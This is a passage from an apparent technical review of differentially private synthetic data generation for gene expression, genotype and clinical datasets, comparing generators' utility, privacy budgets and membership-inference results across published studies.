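| Relative F1 | 0.982 / 0.994 | 0.474 / 0.777 | 0.852 / 0.908 | 1.001 / 0.999 |
| Shared top genes | 0.272 / 0.405 | 0.033 / 0.129 | 0.040 / 0.175 | 0.341 / 0.471 |
| Coverage | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.013 / 0.000 | 0.352 / 0.283 |
| Differential expression | High recovery | Lower recovery than DP-PGM | Best DP method, but lower recovery than the VAE and more false alarms | High recovery, fewer false alarms than the VAE |
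| Co-expression, r > 0.5 | Many true links, but many false ones | No links / real network not recovered | No links / real network not recovered | Few false links, but many true ones missing |
| AUC of the best attack | Up to 0.91 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | Up to 0.57 |

The VAE's entry for co-expression is how Öztürk and colleagues describe the neural networks without DP as a group.

Adding DP at ε = 4 reduced the VAE's relative F1 by about half in the small cohort and about a fifth in the large one. DP-PGM's relative F1 fell much less. The VAE's settings may explain part of the gap, since the team used batches of only 64 patients and DP-SGD usually works better with larger batches.

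The other DP generator, DP-CTGAN, had a relative F1 of 0.310 in the small cohort and 0.083 in the large one. CTGAN without DP scored only slightly higher, at 0.328 and 0.086, so privacy was not the main reason for the low scores. CTGAN suits tables that mix categories and numbers, and it learned little from 978 continuous variables. DP-CTGAN also failed or became unstable below an ε of about 45, because estimating the range of every gene used up much of the privacy budget.

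High coverage is hard to achieve in this many dimensions. The multivariate normal model supported classification as well as real data did, yet it covered only about a third of the patients. DP-PGM's near-zero score means that hardly any of its synthetic patients resemble a real one across all 978 genes, but its data could still be useful.

DP-PGM also did badly on a comparison of each gene's distribution, which surprised the team. This is probably because each gene's values were divided into four groups, and the synthetic data contains only the four group averages. Most of the real range is therefore left empty, however little noise there is. In 2024, Chen and colleagues suggested the same explanation for a similar result.

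### Why classification survives

DP-PGM measures one table for each of the 978 genes and another for each gene paired with the diagnosis. One patient changes one cell by 1 in each of these 1,956 tables, so the sensitivity is √1,956, or about 44. If the budget is spread evenly, Rényi accounting at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ gives noise with a standard deviation of about 57 patients in every cell.

In the breast cancer cohort, each training set had about 875 patients. A table of five subtypes by four activity levels has 20 cells, so each cell has an average of 44 patients. The noise is larger than the typical count, so many individual genes will look wrong.

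A classifier can still work because it adds up evidence from hundreds of genes. Suppose that L genes each carry a similar amount of information about the diagnosis. Because the genes share one privacy budget, the noise on each grows with √L. The classifier's total signal grows with L. Its total noise also grows with L (√L for the noise on each gene, times √L for adding up L independent errors, which partly cancel). The classifier's signal-to-noise ratio therefore stays the same as L increases, while the ratio for a single gene falls as 1/√L.

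Filienko, De Cock and Pentyala (2026), in *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data*, found this pattern. They ran Private-PGM on the larger cancer cohort at ε = 10 with different numbers of genes:

| Genes | Classification accuracy | Recovery of differential expression |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.932 | 0.924 |
| 600 | 0.956 | 0.893 |
| 800 | 0.953 | 0.869 |
| 979 | 0.958 | 0.858 |

Accuracy rose slightly as they added genes, while recovery of individual genes fell steadily.

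The overlap in top genes, shown in the earlier table, supports the same conclusion. In the breast cancer cohort, a classifier trained on DP-PGM's data reached 85% of the F1 score of one trained on real data, but the two shared only 4% of their most important genes. A hospital could use that data to build a diagnostic model, but a biologist who used it to find the genes that distinguish the subtypes would mostly pick the wrong ones.

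Co-expression fails for a different reason. DP-PGM never measures two genes together, so any correlation between them in the synthetic data has to come from the diagnosis. Take two equally common diseases and two genes, each of which differs between the diseases by d standard deviations. If the genes are otherwise unrelated, their overall correlation is

r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4).

This is 0.2 when d is 1 and reaches 0.5 only when d is 2. Weak correlations can survive this way, but strong correlations among patients with the same disease disappear. In the breast cancer cohort, DP-PGM kept some links above 0.3 and none above 0.5.

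In the 2024 comparison, Private-PGM and PrivSyn kept only about half of the positive correlations even without noise, and adding DP barely changed that number, so the noise is not the main cause of this loss.

Measuring every pair of genes is as impractical as it is for SNPs, because the noise would rise to about 900 patients per table cell, more than the whole breast cancer training set. Measuring 977 well-chosen pairs, enough to connect all the genes, would increase the noise by only about 22%, not counting the effect of the privacy budget used to choose them. AIM and MST measure selected pairs, but neither comparison included them, and Chen and colleagues skipped PrivSyn's own step for choosing pairs because it was too demanding. So it is unclear how much co-expression a count-based method could preserve.

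### What a larger cohort improves

With the larger cohort, both the DP-trained VAE and DP-PGM improved at classification. DP-PGM also recovered more of the differential expression, with a recovery rate above 50%, but its co-expression results did not improve.

DP-PGM adds noise of about 57 patients to each cell of its tables in both cohorts. In a table of gene activity and cancer type, the average cell has about 73 patients in the larger cohort and 44 in the smaller one, so the larger cohort's counts are more reliable. More patients can't help with pairs of genes, because DP-PGM has no tables for them.

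With four times as many training patients, the VAE's average gradient has about a quarter of the noise at the same ε and number of updates. This raised relative F1 from 0.474 to 0.777, but the VAE still failed to reproduce co-expression links, even those above 0.3. Öztürk and colleagues think the gradient noise breaks up the correlations between genes.

Part of the improvement may come from the types of cancer compared rather than the size of the cohort. The larger cohort includes cancers of different organs, whose gene activity differs much more than that of breast cancer subtypes, and larger differences are easier to detect through the noise. Researchers would have to train the same generators on random subsets of one cohort to separate this effect from that of size.

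Small groups remain a problem even in a large dataset, because with so few patients per cell the noise determines almost everything about the group. The rarest breast cancer subtype has about 40 patients, which leaves roughly eight per cell in the training data, and the smallest leukaemia class in the 2024 comparison had 12, or three per cell.

Pooling patients from several hospitals would help with rare diseases, and Filienko and colleagues studied how to do this without any hospital revealing its records. Each hospital splits its encrypted data among three servers, which jointly calculate the noisy tables without access to the individual values. The synthetic data was about as good as when one institution held all the records. With 979 genes and 4,323 patients, the calculation took about seven minutes if all servers followed the protocol, and nearly six hours with protection against a server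 that deviates from it. In both versions, as in the two comparisons, the stated ε does not account for some preparatory steps on the real data.

### What chance-level attacks mean at ε = 50

Öztürk and colleagues also varied ε from 1 to 50. Utility and differential expression results generally improved as ε rose, while the attacks continued to perform close to guessing. This does not establish that hospitals can use an ε of 50 to get better data without weakening privacy.

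At ε = 50 the DP theorem rules out practically nothing. However, DP-PGM is simple enough that we can calculate how well the strongest possible attacker could do. This attacker sees the noisy tables and knows every patient except the target, whose data changes the tables by a total distance of about 44. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the attacker must distinguish two bell curves whose centres are d = 44/σ standard deviations apart. The attacker's AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

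| ε | Noise per cell (patients) | d | Best possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 7 | 6.3 | Above 0.999 |

So at ε = 50 this attacker would almost never be wrong. The attackers in the comparison did no better than guessing because they saw only synthetic records, which themselves vary at random, and did not know the other patients. A hospital that publishes only synthetic records may well get far more protection than ε = 50 implies, but that protection depends on attackers remaining weak, which nobody has proved.

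The attacks also had limitations. Öztürk and colleagues measured how close a person's record was to the synthetic data, or how confidently a classifier trained on that data classified it. They did not train shadow models. The AUC is also an average, so it can hide a few badly exposed patients. However, the attacker had the advantage of holding each patient's exact record, measured and processed in the same way as the training data.

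Some of their figures are also inconsistent. For the diffusion model and a Wasserstein GAN, they report an AUC of at most 0.57, but also that attacks identified up to 72% of members at a false positive rate of 10%. An attack with that true positive rate must have an AUC of at least 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.65. Tied scores in the attack could produce this error. This matters for DP-PGM because the only sign that it leaked anything was a raised true positive rate of the same kind, with an AUC still near 0.5.

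A weak attack can make a model look safer than it is. The multivariate normal model has no privacy guarantee, but its AUC of at most 0.57 makes it look fairly safe. Each cancer type in these cohorts probably has fewer training patients than the 978 genes. A covariance calculated from n patients allows variation in at most n − 1 directions, so the synthetic patients of that type vary only in those directions, as do the real training patients. Anyone else's profile would almost certainly vary in other directions too. An attacker could therefore measure the distance from a person's profile to the space that the synthetic records span, and expect it to be close to zero only for members. The model adds noise in every direction for numerical stability, but if that noise is small, this attack should work nearly every time.

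Attacks on expression data are already improving. In *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data*, Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a VAE trained without DP from the 2026 round of the challenge, using only its output and a reference cohort of 824 patients. They first removed the 100 directions in which patients vary most. These mainly reflect the type of cancer, which any good generator reproduces, so what remains is more specific to each patient. Removing them raised the AUC from 0.825 to 0.895, and the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate from 38% to 60%.

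The same step left the AUC for the breast cancer cohort unchanged at 0.72. Tucker and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a separate reference cohort, and warn that a release could become easier to attack as more expression data becomes public. The best results come from a single split of the data, so they need confirmation. The challenge also released data from a version of DP-PGM with ε = 10, but the team left attacking it for later work.

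### Whole transcriptomes, other diseases and single cells

Both comparisons used about 1,000 genes, while a full bulk RNA-seq dataset has around 20,000. At that size, the noise in each of DP-PGM's cells would be about 4.5 times as large, or roughly 260 patients at ε = 4. Classification might still work, for the same reason as before, but results for individual genes would be much worse. Computing time is less of an obstacle, since Filienko and colleagues estimate that their slower, more secure version would need about six days for 20,000 genes.

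The 2026 comparison used only cancer patients, and the four named diseases in the 2024 comparison were all leukaemias. Cancer changes gene activity strongly, so diseases with subtler effects would probably be harder to reproduce. The results for breast cancer subtypes, which resemble each other more than cancers of different organs do, suggest the same.

Researchers have begun to extend the tests to other kinds of data, so far mostly without DP. In *Synthesis of Ovarian Cancer Multi-Omics Datasets*, Boyenval, Malyutina and colleagues (2026) trained three VAEs on 632 tumour samples from 255 patients. The models generated gene expression data together with copy-number changes, which are gains or losses of stretches of DNA. The model that scored best on several measures of fidelity also produced the records closest to its training data. This is a reason to measure the privacy risk before choosing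 a generator for its fidelity, though it doesn't prove a leak.

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures each cell separately, so one donor contributes hundreds or thousands of records. The privacy guarantee would have to cover all of a donor's cells together, which would require more noise. Chen and colleagues left single-cell data out of their comparison for this reason.

The 2026 challenge used a single-cell dataset called OneK1K, with 633,711 training cells from 490 donors, or about 1,293 cells per donor. An ε of 0.01 per cell would add up to about 13 per donor. For patient-level privacy, the relevant sample size is closer to the 490 donors than to the 633,711 cells.

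*Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (Giledereli, Temiz and Sattarzadeh Khanehbargh, 2026) compared three generators trained without DP. One of them, scGFT, makes a synthetic cell by altering a real one. In its standard form, it changes only the genes that vary most between cells and copies the rest. The attack on that version had an AUC of 1.0, so it identified every member. When the team instead drew the remaining genes' values at random, based on their average levels, the AUC fell to 0.74 with small alterations to the variable genes and 0.49 with larger ones.

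Giledereli and colleagues' distance-based attack had an AUC of 0.50 against a diffusion model that also drew the less variable genes at random. They used only this attack, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the generators would withstand a stronger one.

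## Does it work for genotypes?

Nobody appears to have published a deep generative model of genotypes with a formal DP guarantee. In the nearest work, *DP-SNP-TIHMM*, Rahimian and Fritz (2025) used DP-SGD to train a simpler model, a hidden Markov model, on stretches of up to 500 SNPs. At ε = 10, the model roughly followed the real allele frequencies but kept only about half of the LD that it captured when trained without DP.

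### What the data has to keep

Nearly every genetic analysis starts from allele frequencies. Researchers also rely on LD, which lets them fill in SNPs that a study did not measure (imputation) and narrow an association to one stretch of the genome. Population structure matters because people with shared ancestry have similar genotypes across the genome. If an analysis ignores this, a SNP that is merely more common in one ancestry group can look like a cause of any disease that is also more common in that group. Most users also want the associations between SNPs and disease, which are usually weak, and some want rare variants, which can have large effects.

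DP conflicts directly with keeping rare variants. Suppose a generator never invents variants, so one that no training patient carries cannot appear in the synthetic data. By the definition of DP, a variant with a single carrier can then appear with probability at most δ. Applying the definition once per carrier gives a limit for k carriers of

δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the limit is 0.9% for five carriers, and it no longer restricts anything at ten. A generator can avoid the limit by producing variants that are absent from its training data, but then a rare variant in the synthetic data is poor evidence that any patient has it.

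### Artificial genomes without DP

Yelmen, Decelle and colleagues (2021), in *Creating artificial human genomes using generative neural networks*, trained a GAN and a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) on data from the 1000 Genomes Project and from 1,000 Estonians. With 805 SNPs spread over the genome, both networks reproduced the African, European and Asian clusters, but a Markov chain, which draws each SNP based on the ones just before it, did not. In a region of 10,000 SNPs, LD in the artificial genomes correlated with real LD at 0.94 to 0.98, though the GAN missed many of the less common alleles.

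The RBM's artificial genomes were suspiciously close to the training data. HAPGEN2, an older simulator that recombines real sequences, closely matched the statistics of the real data, but 747 of its sequences were exact copies. The same group later tried a Wasserstein GAN, a VAE and a conditional RBM on larger datasets, according to the review *Generative Adversarial Networks for Omics Data*.

Later generators cover far more of the genome. Burgess, Hosking and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-hardened and hallucination-resistant synthetic data generation with logic-solvers*, generated 11.7 million SNPs with Genomator, which uses a logic solver instead of a neural network. It picks a group of similar real people and finds a new genome in which almost every pair of values also appears in that group.

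*HELICS* (Abdel-Azim and Lin, 2026) describes the largest neural network, trained on about 604,000 common SNPs from more than 417,000 UK Biobank participants. Autoencoders, one per chromosome, compress the SNPs into 4,096 short lists of numbers for the whole genome. A transformer then learns to turn random numbers into realistic lists by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion.

Abdel-Azim and Lin compared the synthetic allele frequencies on chromosome 15 with those of a separate cohort. The R² was 0.992 over all SNPs but only 0.362 for SNPs with a frequency between 1% and 5%. The same comparison using real UK Biobank participants gave 0.998 and 0.950, respectively. Fidelity was also lower for ancestry groups with few participants.

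*SNPgen* (2026) uses a latent diffusion model to generate only 1,024 to 2,048 SNPs, chosen for their association with a disease. The model was trained on data from 458,724 UK Biobank participants. For coronary artery disease, breast cancer, and type 1 and type 2 diabetes, risk models trained on the synthetic data predicted disease about as well as models trained on real data.

The privacy evidence for these generators is much weaker. Abdel-Azim and Lin checked distances to the nearest synthetic genome and looked for close kinship with training participants. Such checks can miss the kind of leak that Oprisanu and colleagues found with shadow models. *PRISM-G* (Correa Rojo, Moreau and Ertaylan, 2026) scored an RBM at zero or nearly zero for closeness to real genomes but at 0.555 out of 1 for leakage through rare variants. Burgess and colleagues describe some of Genomator's output as provably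 private. They check whether any one person appears in all of 500 possible training groups that could have produced a given synthetic genome, which is not a test of DP.

*Generating Synthetic Genotypes using Diffusion Models* (2024) leaves DP to future work and warns that it may reduce performance. Adding noise to the gradients would not be enough to make HELICS differentially private. Part of the autoencoders' loss compares the allele frequencies and LD of a whole batch with the real ones, so each person's gradient depends on everyone else in the batch, and clipping it would not limit that person's influence. The final model is also adjusted using statistics of the training genotypes, which would need protection too. But DP-SGD works best on datasets with many people, so a biobank of this size is probably the best place to try it.

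### A hidden Markov model trained with DP

A hidden Markov model generates a person's genotypes in order along the chromosome. At each SNP the model is in one of H hidden states, and each state has its own probabilities of producing a 0, 1 or 2. The current state also determines the probability of moving to each state at the next SNP.

The idea comes from a genetic model that Li and Stephens proposed in 2003. It treats a chromosome as a patchwork of segments copied from other people's chromosomes, and the hidden state is the sequence being copied. Standard imputation software works this way. Rahimian and Fritz's version is looser, because it learns its states from the data and works on genotypes rather than separately on the chromosomes inherited from each parent.

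The probability of a genotype sequence x₁, …, x_L is a sum over all possible sequences of hidden states z:

Σ π(z₁) · e(x₁ | z₁) · τ₁(z₁, z₂) · e(x₂ | z₂) · … · τ_(L−1)(z_(L−1), z_L) · e(x_L | z_L).

Here π gives the probability of each starting state, e the probability of each genotype in a given state, and τᵢ the probability of each transition between states after SNP i. The sum is over H^L sequences of states, but an algorithm that works along the chromosome computes it in about H²L steps.

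Ordinary hidden Markov models use the same transition matrix τ at every position. Rahimian and Fritz learn a separate one for each position, which lets the model represent local LD and allele frequencies. With 500 SNPs, the model has about 50,000 parameters if it uses 10 states and about 5 million if it uses 100. They train it with DP-SGD, as they would a neural network, but it has no layers and is not a deep model.

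Each person's loss is the negative log probability of their whole sequence, so one gradient vector covers every SNP. Clipping that vector to length at most C limits the person's whole contribution, however strongly their SNPs are correlated, so the privacy guarantee covers anything an attacker might infer about them through LD.

Randomising each SNP separately doesn't have this advantage. If ten SNPs always agree, an attacker sees ten noisy copies of the same value and can take a majority vote. To protect against this, each of L SNPs can have only ε/L of the privacy budget. At ε = 10 and 500 SNPs, randomised response then keeps the true genotype 33.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a random guess.

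Clipping the gradient of the whole sequence still weakens the signal from each position as sequences get longer. If all L positions contribute equally to the gradient, each contributes at most C/√L after clipping, where C is the clipping norm. The signal therefore falls by the same factor of √L that raises the noise on allele counts. The privacy guarantee also does not account for relatedness between people.

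### How well it worked

Rahimian and Fritz trained on data from 2,036 people in 1000 Genomes, using the first 100, 200 or 500 SNPs of chromosomes X and 22. They set δ to 10⁻⁴ and ε to 1, 5 or 10.

At ε = 1, the synthetic allele frequencies were a smoothed version of the real ones, with the peaks and troughs pulled towards the middle. The smoothing was worse with 10 hidden states than with 2. At ε = 10, the larger model followed individual peaks more closely than the smaller one, so the best model size depends on the privacy budget.

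They also measured Nei's genetic distance,

−ln(P_AB / √(P_A · P_B)),

where P_AB is the chance that an allele from the real data matches one from the synthetic data, and P_A and P_B are the chances of a match within each dataset. Studies of other kinds of variant found distances of about 0.001 between closely related East Asian populations and above 0.01 between continents. Without DP, the best models were about 0.00001 from the real data.

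With DP, at every sequence length, the models with position-specific moves came closer to the real data than those with a single τ, most clearly at 500 SNPs. The single-τ models did not improve with more states or a larger ε. At 100 SNPs, models with 100 states did worse than those with fewer, and at 500 SNPs, models with 50 or more states did not fit in the graphics card's memory. Randomised response did worse than substituting SNPs from another chromosome.

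To test LD, Rahimian and Fritz found each SNP's most strongly correlated partner in the real data and checked whether it had the same partner in the synthetic data. The results for 500 SNPs were:

| Method | ε | Same partner, chromosome X | Same partner, chromosome 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 states | No DP | 61% | 60% |
| 50 states | No DP | 46% | 45% |
| 100 states | No DP | 45% | 44% |
| 10 states | 10 | 31% | 34% |
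| 10 states | 100 | 31% | 32% |
| Randomised response | 100 | 13% | 13% |
| Randomised response | 500 | 25% | 25% |
| Randomised response | 5,000 | 96% | 98% |

The models kept correlations between close neighbours best and mostly lost the long-range ones. Models with 50 or 100 states recovered more of the long-range pattern but kept the correlations between neighbours less well.

Surprisingly, raising ε from 10 to 100 did not help, which may be due to the batch size of 8. By Rényi accounting, the noise in each update was roughly 40 times as large as the gradient could be at ε = 1, 15 times at ε = 10 and still 9 times at ε = 100. A batch size of 256 would lower this ratio to about 1 at ε = 10 for the same number of passes through the data, but with far fewer updates. These results may therefore understate what the model can do.

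### Finding disease associations

The 1000 Genomes data includes no diseases, so Rahimian and Fritz invented one. They picked a SNP at random, labelled everyone with two copies of the less common allele as a case, and moved people between the groups at random to balance them. They trained one 500-SNP model on the cases and another on the controls, with about 1,000 people each, and relaxed ε to 10, 50 or 100. They then ran the usual association test on 2,000 synthetic people from each model. For each SNP, the test statistic is

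χ² = 2N · [(2r₀ + r₁)S − (2s₀ + s₁)R]² / [R · S · (2n₀ + n₁)(n₁ + 2n₂)],

where r, s and n count the cases, controls and everyone with genotype 0, 1 or 2, and R, S and N are the group totals. It is large when the allele frequencies of cases and controls differ by more than chance would explain.

The models found more of the true top five and top ten SNPs than random selection would. The paper gives the chance rates as 10% and 20%, but for random picks from 500 SNPs they are 1% and 2%, so the models beat chance by more than the paper states. Models with ten states did better than those with five. On chromosome 22, where the leading SNPs had almost identical p-values, even the models without DP failed to identify the top one.

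This was an easy test, because the disease depended almost entirely on one SNP. The smallest p-value on chromosome X was 6 × 10⁻⁹⁶, while geneticists normally accept an association below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The weak associations typical of common diseases would be much harder to preserve.

### Known biology or a flexible model?

Position-specific transitions improved the results far more than extra hidden states did. This suggests that when noise limits how much a model can learn, it helps to build in known genetics, in this case that linkage disequilibrium is mostly local and varies along the genome.

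Results from generators without DP agree, but they also show a weakness of local models. In Burgess and colleagues' comparison, a Markov chain reproduced local LD better than Genomator, a Wasserstein GAN or a conditional RBM, but it reproduced population structure much worse than Genomator or the GAN. Rahimian and Fritz did not test population structure, but their models probably lost some of it, because ancestry creates correlations between distant SNPs and the models mostly lost those correlations.

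They also did not compare the model with a DP neural network or a count-based method, and the latter could be competitive. If the hidden Markov model has three states, and each state always produces one particular genotype, it becomes a chain in which each SNP depends only on the one before. Private-PGM could fit the same chain from 499 tables, one for each pair of neighbouring SNPs. With their 2,036 people and δ, the noise would be about 70 people per cell at ε = 1 and 10 at ε = 10, against an average count of 226.

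General-purpose methods have to search for which tables to use. Jiang, Ji and Ayday (2026), in *PROVGEN*, found that PrivBayes and a similar method, DPSyn, could handle only about 130 SNPs. A method that assumes neighbouring SNPs matter most doesn't need this search, which may help more than the hidden states do.

Neither approach is close to covering a genome. Chromosome X alone has over 107,000 SNPs in the 1000 Genomes data. Covering it in stretches of 500 SNPs would take more than 200 models, which would have to share one privacy budget because they would all train on the same people. It would also lose the linkage disequilibrium (LD) between stretches.

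### Publishing association statistics instead

A consortium that only wants to report which SNPs are linked to a disease can skip synthetic data and publish the test results with DP. Fienberg and colleagues proposed this in 2011 for allele frequencies, χ² statistics and p-values. *Scalable Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing Methodology for Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2014) extended the χ² method to any number of cases and controls, and proposed choosing the top SNPs with the exponential mechanism, which AIM also uses to choose tables.

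A version by Johnson and Shmatikov scores each SNP by how many people's records would have to change to make a significant result insignificant. SNPs that are not significant get negative scores. Changing one person's record moves any score by at most 1, however many SNPs the study tested. Suppose the consortium wants five SNPs at a total ε of 1, or 0.2 for each choice. A SNP whose score is 100 higher than another's is e^(0.2 × 100 / 2) ≈ 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. If its score is 10 higher, it is 2.7 times as likely.

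The privacy loss therefore depends on how many SNPs the consortium reports. The lead that a true association needs over the other SNPs grows only with the logarithm of the number tested. In Rahimian and Fritz's experiment, a fast approximation of this method consistently beat their DP models at finding the top SNPs, even though it used the stricter replace-one definition.

This is clearly the better choice for a known question, but such releases usually list only two to five SNPs, and every new question uses more of the privacy budget. A synthetic dataset can support any number of further analyses, though less accurately.

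### Adding noise to the genotypes themselves

Jiang and colleagues keep the real table and randomise its entries. Their purpose is narrow: a reviewer should be able to rerun a published association study and notice calculation errors. They state that the data is not meant for new research. The method has four steps:

1. Write genotypes 0, 1 and 2 as the bit pairs 00, 01 and 11.
2. Flip each bit at random, with a probability based on ε and on the correlations between SNPs in public data.
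3. Flip further bits until each SNP's allele frequency matches a published value.
4. Turn the bits back into genotypes.

*Privacy-Preserving Sharing of Genomic Datasets for Research Outcome Validation* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reports error rates on three datasets of 60 to 401 people and about 9,000 to 28,000 SNPs. At ε = 1, between 35% and 41% of the entries were wrong. At ε = 10,000, the range was 34% to 39%, so the privacy budget made almost no difference.

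This is because step 2 flips each bit with probability 1/(1 + e^κ), where κ is proportional to ε divided by the number of bits per person. With 9,091 SNPs and ε = 1, every flip probability is within half a percentage point of 50%. The output of step 2 is therefore almost random, and nearly all the useful information in the final table comes from the allele frequencies in step 3.

Those frequencies may come from the study itself, published without noise. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the combined release then has no formal guarantee. Homer and colleagues attacked this kind of release. Jiang and colleagues report that their method can still detect errors when the frequencies also have DP protection. But in a study of 60 people, a strong guarantee would require too much noise for a reviewer to check anything. At ε = 1, Gaussian noise on 9,091 frequencies would have a standard deviation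 of about 7.7, while the frequencies themselves range from 0 to 1.

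## Does it work for clinical tables?

DP generators have produced useful clinical tables when the columns were few or simple and the test looked for a strong pattern. They have done badly on research cohorts with many continuous measurements, and on small groups of patients followed over time.

### A blood pressure trial

In *Privacy-Preserving Generative Deep Neural Networks Support Clinical Data Sharing* (2019), Beaulieu-Jones, Wu and colleagues argued for using DP generators in medicine. They used data from SPRINT, a trial that compared two targets for systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) in people with high blood pressure. The target was below 120 mm Hg in the intensive arm and below 140 in the standard arm.

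Of the 9,361 participants, 6,502 had measurements from all of the first 12 visits. The team trained a GAN on 6,000 of them and kept the other 502 for testing. Each record contained the systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and number of medications at each visit, 36 numbers in all. Only the discriminator used data from real participants, and the team trained it with DP-SGD at ε = 3.5 and δ below 10⁻⁵. Each participant's data formed a single record, so the privacy guarantee covered all 12 visits together.

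The synthetic data kept most of the correlations. The team calculated the correlation between every pair of columns in the real and synthetic data, then compared the two sets of values. Their rank correlation was 0.92 with DP and 0.96 without it. The synthetic data also reflected how doctors had treated people. When a participant's blood pressure was above target, the number of medications went up about 15% of the time in both the real data and the synthetic data made with DP.

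Three cardiologists each rated the charts of 50 real and 50 synthetic participants for realism out of 10, without knowing which were which. The average rating was 5.26 for real participants and 5.18 for synthetic ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The cardiologists correctly guessed the treatment arm for 77% of the real charts and 83% of the synthetic ones.

The team then trained several kinds of classifier on synthetic participants to predict the treatment arm, and tested them on the 502 real participants. These classifiers relied on much the same measurements as classifiers trained on real data. But this was a fairly easy test, because the trial's purpose was to make blood pressure differ between the arms, so data from nearly every visit help predict the arm.

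A harder test used MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The team trained the GAN on five readings of each of nine vital signs from 7,500 patients, then trained classifiers on the synthetic data to predict heart failure. These classifiers did about as well as those trained on real data.

Both experiments left out participants with missing measurements, who made up 31% of those in SPRINT. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues expected the method to suit a limited set of variables from a large trial and warned that small trials might have too few participants to train a network.

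### The cost of choosing a generator

A GAN's output can get better or worse from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next, so the final generator may not be the best. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore drew synthetic participants from generators saved at several epochs.

Saving intermediate versions of the network doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because DP-SGD covers all of them. But choosing between them can reveal information about real participants if the choice depends on their data. Suppose two generators are almost tied, and one participant's record decides which looks better. Anyone who sees which generator the team published then learns something about that participant.

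The team allowed an ε of 0.05 for each generator it selected, up to a total of 0.5. Adding this to the 3.5 for training gives an overall guarantee of ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If an attacker starts at even odds, the added 0.5 raises their highest possible belief from 97.1% to 98.2%.

With a privacy budget of 0.05, the exponential mechanism can choose only roughly between generators. If one generator's classifier labeled 100 more of the 6,000 real participants correctly than another's, that generator would be about 12 times as likely to be chosen. With a lead of 10 participants, it would be only 1.3 times as likely.

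### Alzheimer's research cohorts

Winzell, Arvidsson and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *Benchmarking privacy and utility in synthetic tabular cohorts for Alzheimer's disease research*. They used 18 columns from 2,430 participants in ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, and 23 columns from 4,492 participants in A4, a trial in people without symptoms. The columns included brain scan measurements, cognitive tests and genetic risk. They trained the generators on 80% of each cohort.

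Two of the five generators had DP. DataSynthesizer builds a Bayesian network with the same algorithm as PrivBayes, and TableDiffusion is a diffusion model trained with DP-SGD. The team also ran DataSynthesizer without DP. Of the other three, CTGAN and TabPFN are neural networks, and Synthpop uses decision trees.

One test was to predict a participant's diagnosis. Another was to predict whether they had abnormal levels of amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. The table gives the AUC on real participants for one type of classifier, a support vector machine:

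| Training data | ε | Diagnosis, ADNI | Amyloid, ADNI | Amyloid, A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.869 | 0.868 | 0.947 |
| Synthpop | No DP | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.942 |
| CTGAN | No DP | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.880 |
| DataSynthesizer | No DP | 0.857 | 0.860 | 0.944 |
| DataSynthesizer | 100 | 0.852 | 0.741 | 0.827 |
| DataSynthesizer | 10 | 0.720 | 0.540 | 0.735 |
| DataSynthesizer | 5 | 0.650 | 0.513 | 0.717 |
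| TableDiffusion | 100 | 0.702 | 0.750 | 0.505 |
| TableDiffusion | 10 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.527 |
| TableDiffusion | 1 | 0.537 | 0.544 | 0.521 |

At ε = 5, DataSynthesizer's data was almost useless for predicting amyloid in ADNI. TableDiffusion did better on that task at ε = 10 but hardly improved further at ε = 100, so privacy noise was probably not its main problem. Winzell and colleagues think the cohorts were too small to train the neural networks properly, which would also explain why CTGAN fell short even without privacy noise.

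Across all tasks and both types of classifier, 161 of 168 results were significantly worse than those from real data. Of the other seven, only one came from a DP method, DataSynthesizer at ε = 200, which was used to predict cognitive test scores in A4. The A4 participants had no symptoms, so their scores probably varied little enough for even a crude model to predict them well.

The noise also distorted basic facts about the cohort by spreading the values in each column more evenly over their range. In ADNI, this pushed the average amyloid measurement above the cut-off for an abnormal result, and in some synthetic datasets nearly everyone became amyloid-positive.

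The DP methods scored well on the privacy measures. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, TableDiffusion at ε = 1 scored 0.97 for privacy and 0.31 for utility, while Synthpop scored 0.76 for privacy and 0.77 for utility. About half of the real ADNI participants were closer to a Synthpop record than to any other real participant. But several of the privacy measures are based on the distance between synthetic and real records, so a generator can score well by producing records that don't resemble any real participant.

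### Students' sleep and stress

Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025), in *Aim High, Stay Private*, had more success with AIM. Their data came from a study of about 600 first-year students at the University of Vermont, who filled in weekly surveys and wore rings that tracked their sleep and heart rate. The team made synthetic versions of a 108-column survey table and a 19-column table of mostly ring measurements.

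They used the survey table to predict students' stress scores from the 12 columns most strongly correlated with stress. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in stress that the model explains. They used the ring table to repeat a published regression that estimates how stress changes over the semester and with sleep. In the real data, a student's stress score was about 0.9 points lower for each hour they slept beyond their own average.

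| ε | R² for stress | Change in stress per week | Change in stress per extra hour of sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.710 | −0.331 | −0.897 |
| 1 | 0.386 | −0.048 | +0.130 |
| 2 | 0.606 | −0.156 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.680 | −0.210 | −0.316 |
| 10 | 0.693 | −0.334 | −0.214 |
| 20 | 0.641 | −0.270 | −0.944 |
| 50 | 0.726 | −0.404 | −0.576 |
| 100 | 0.733 | −0.460 | −0.679 |

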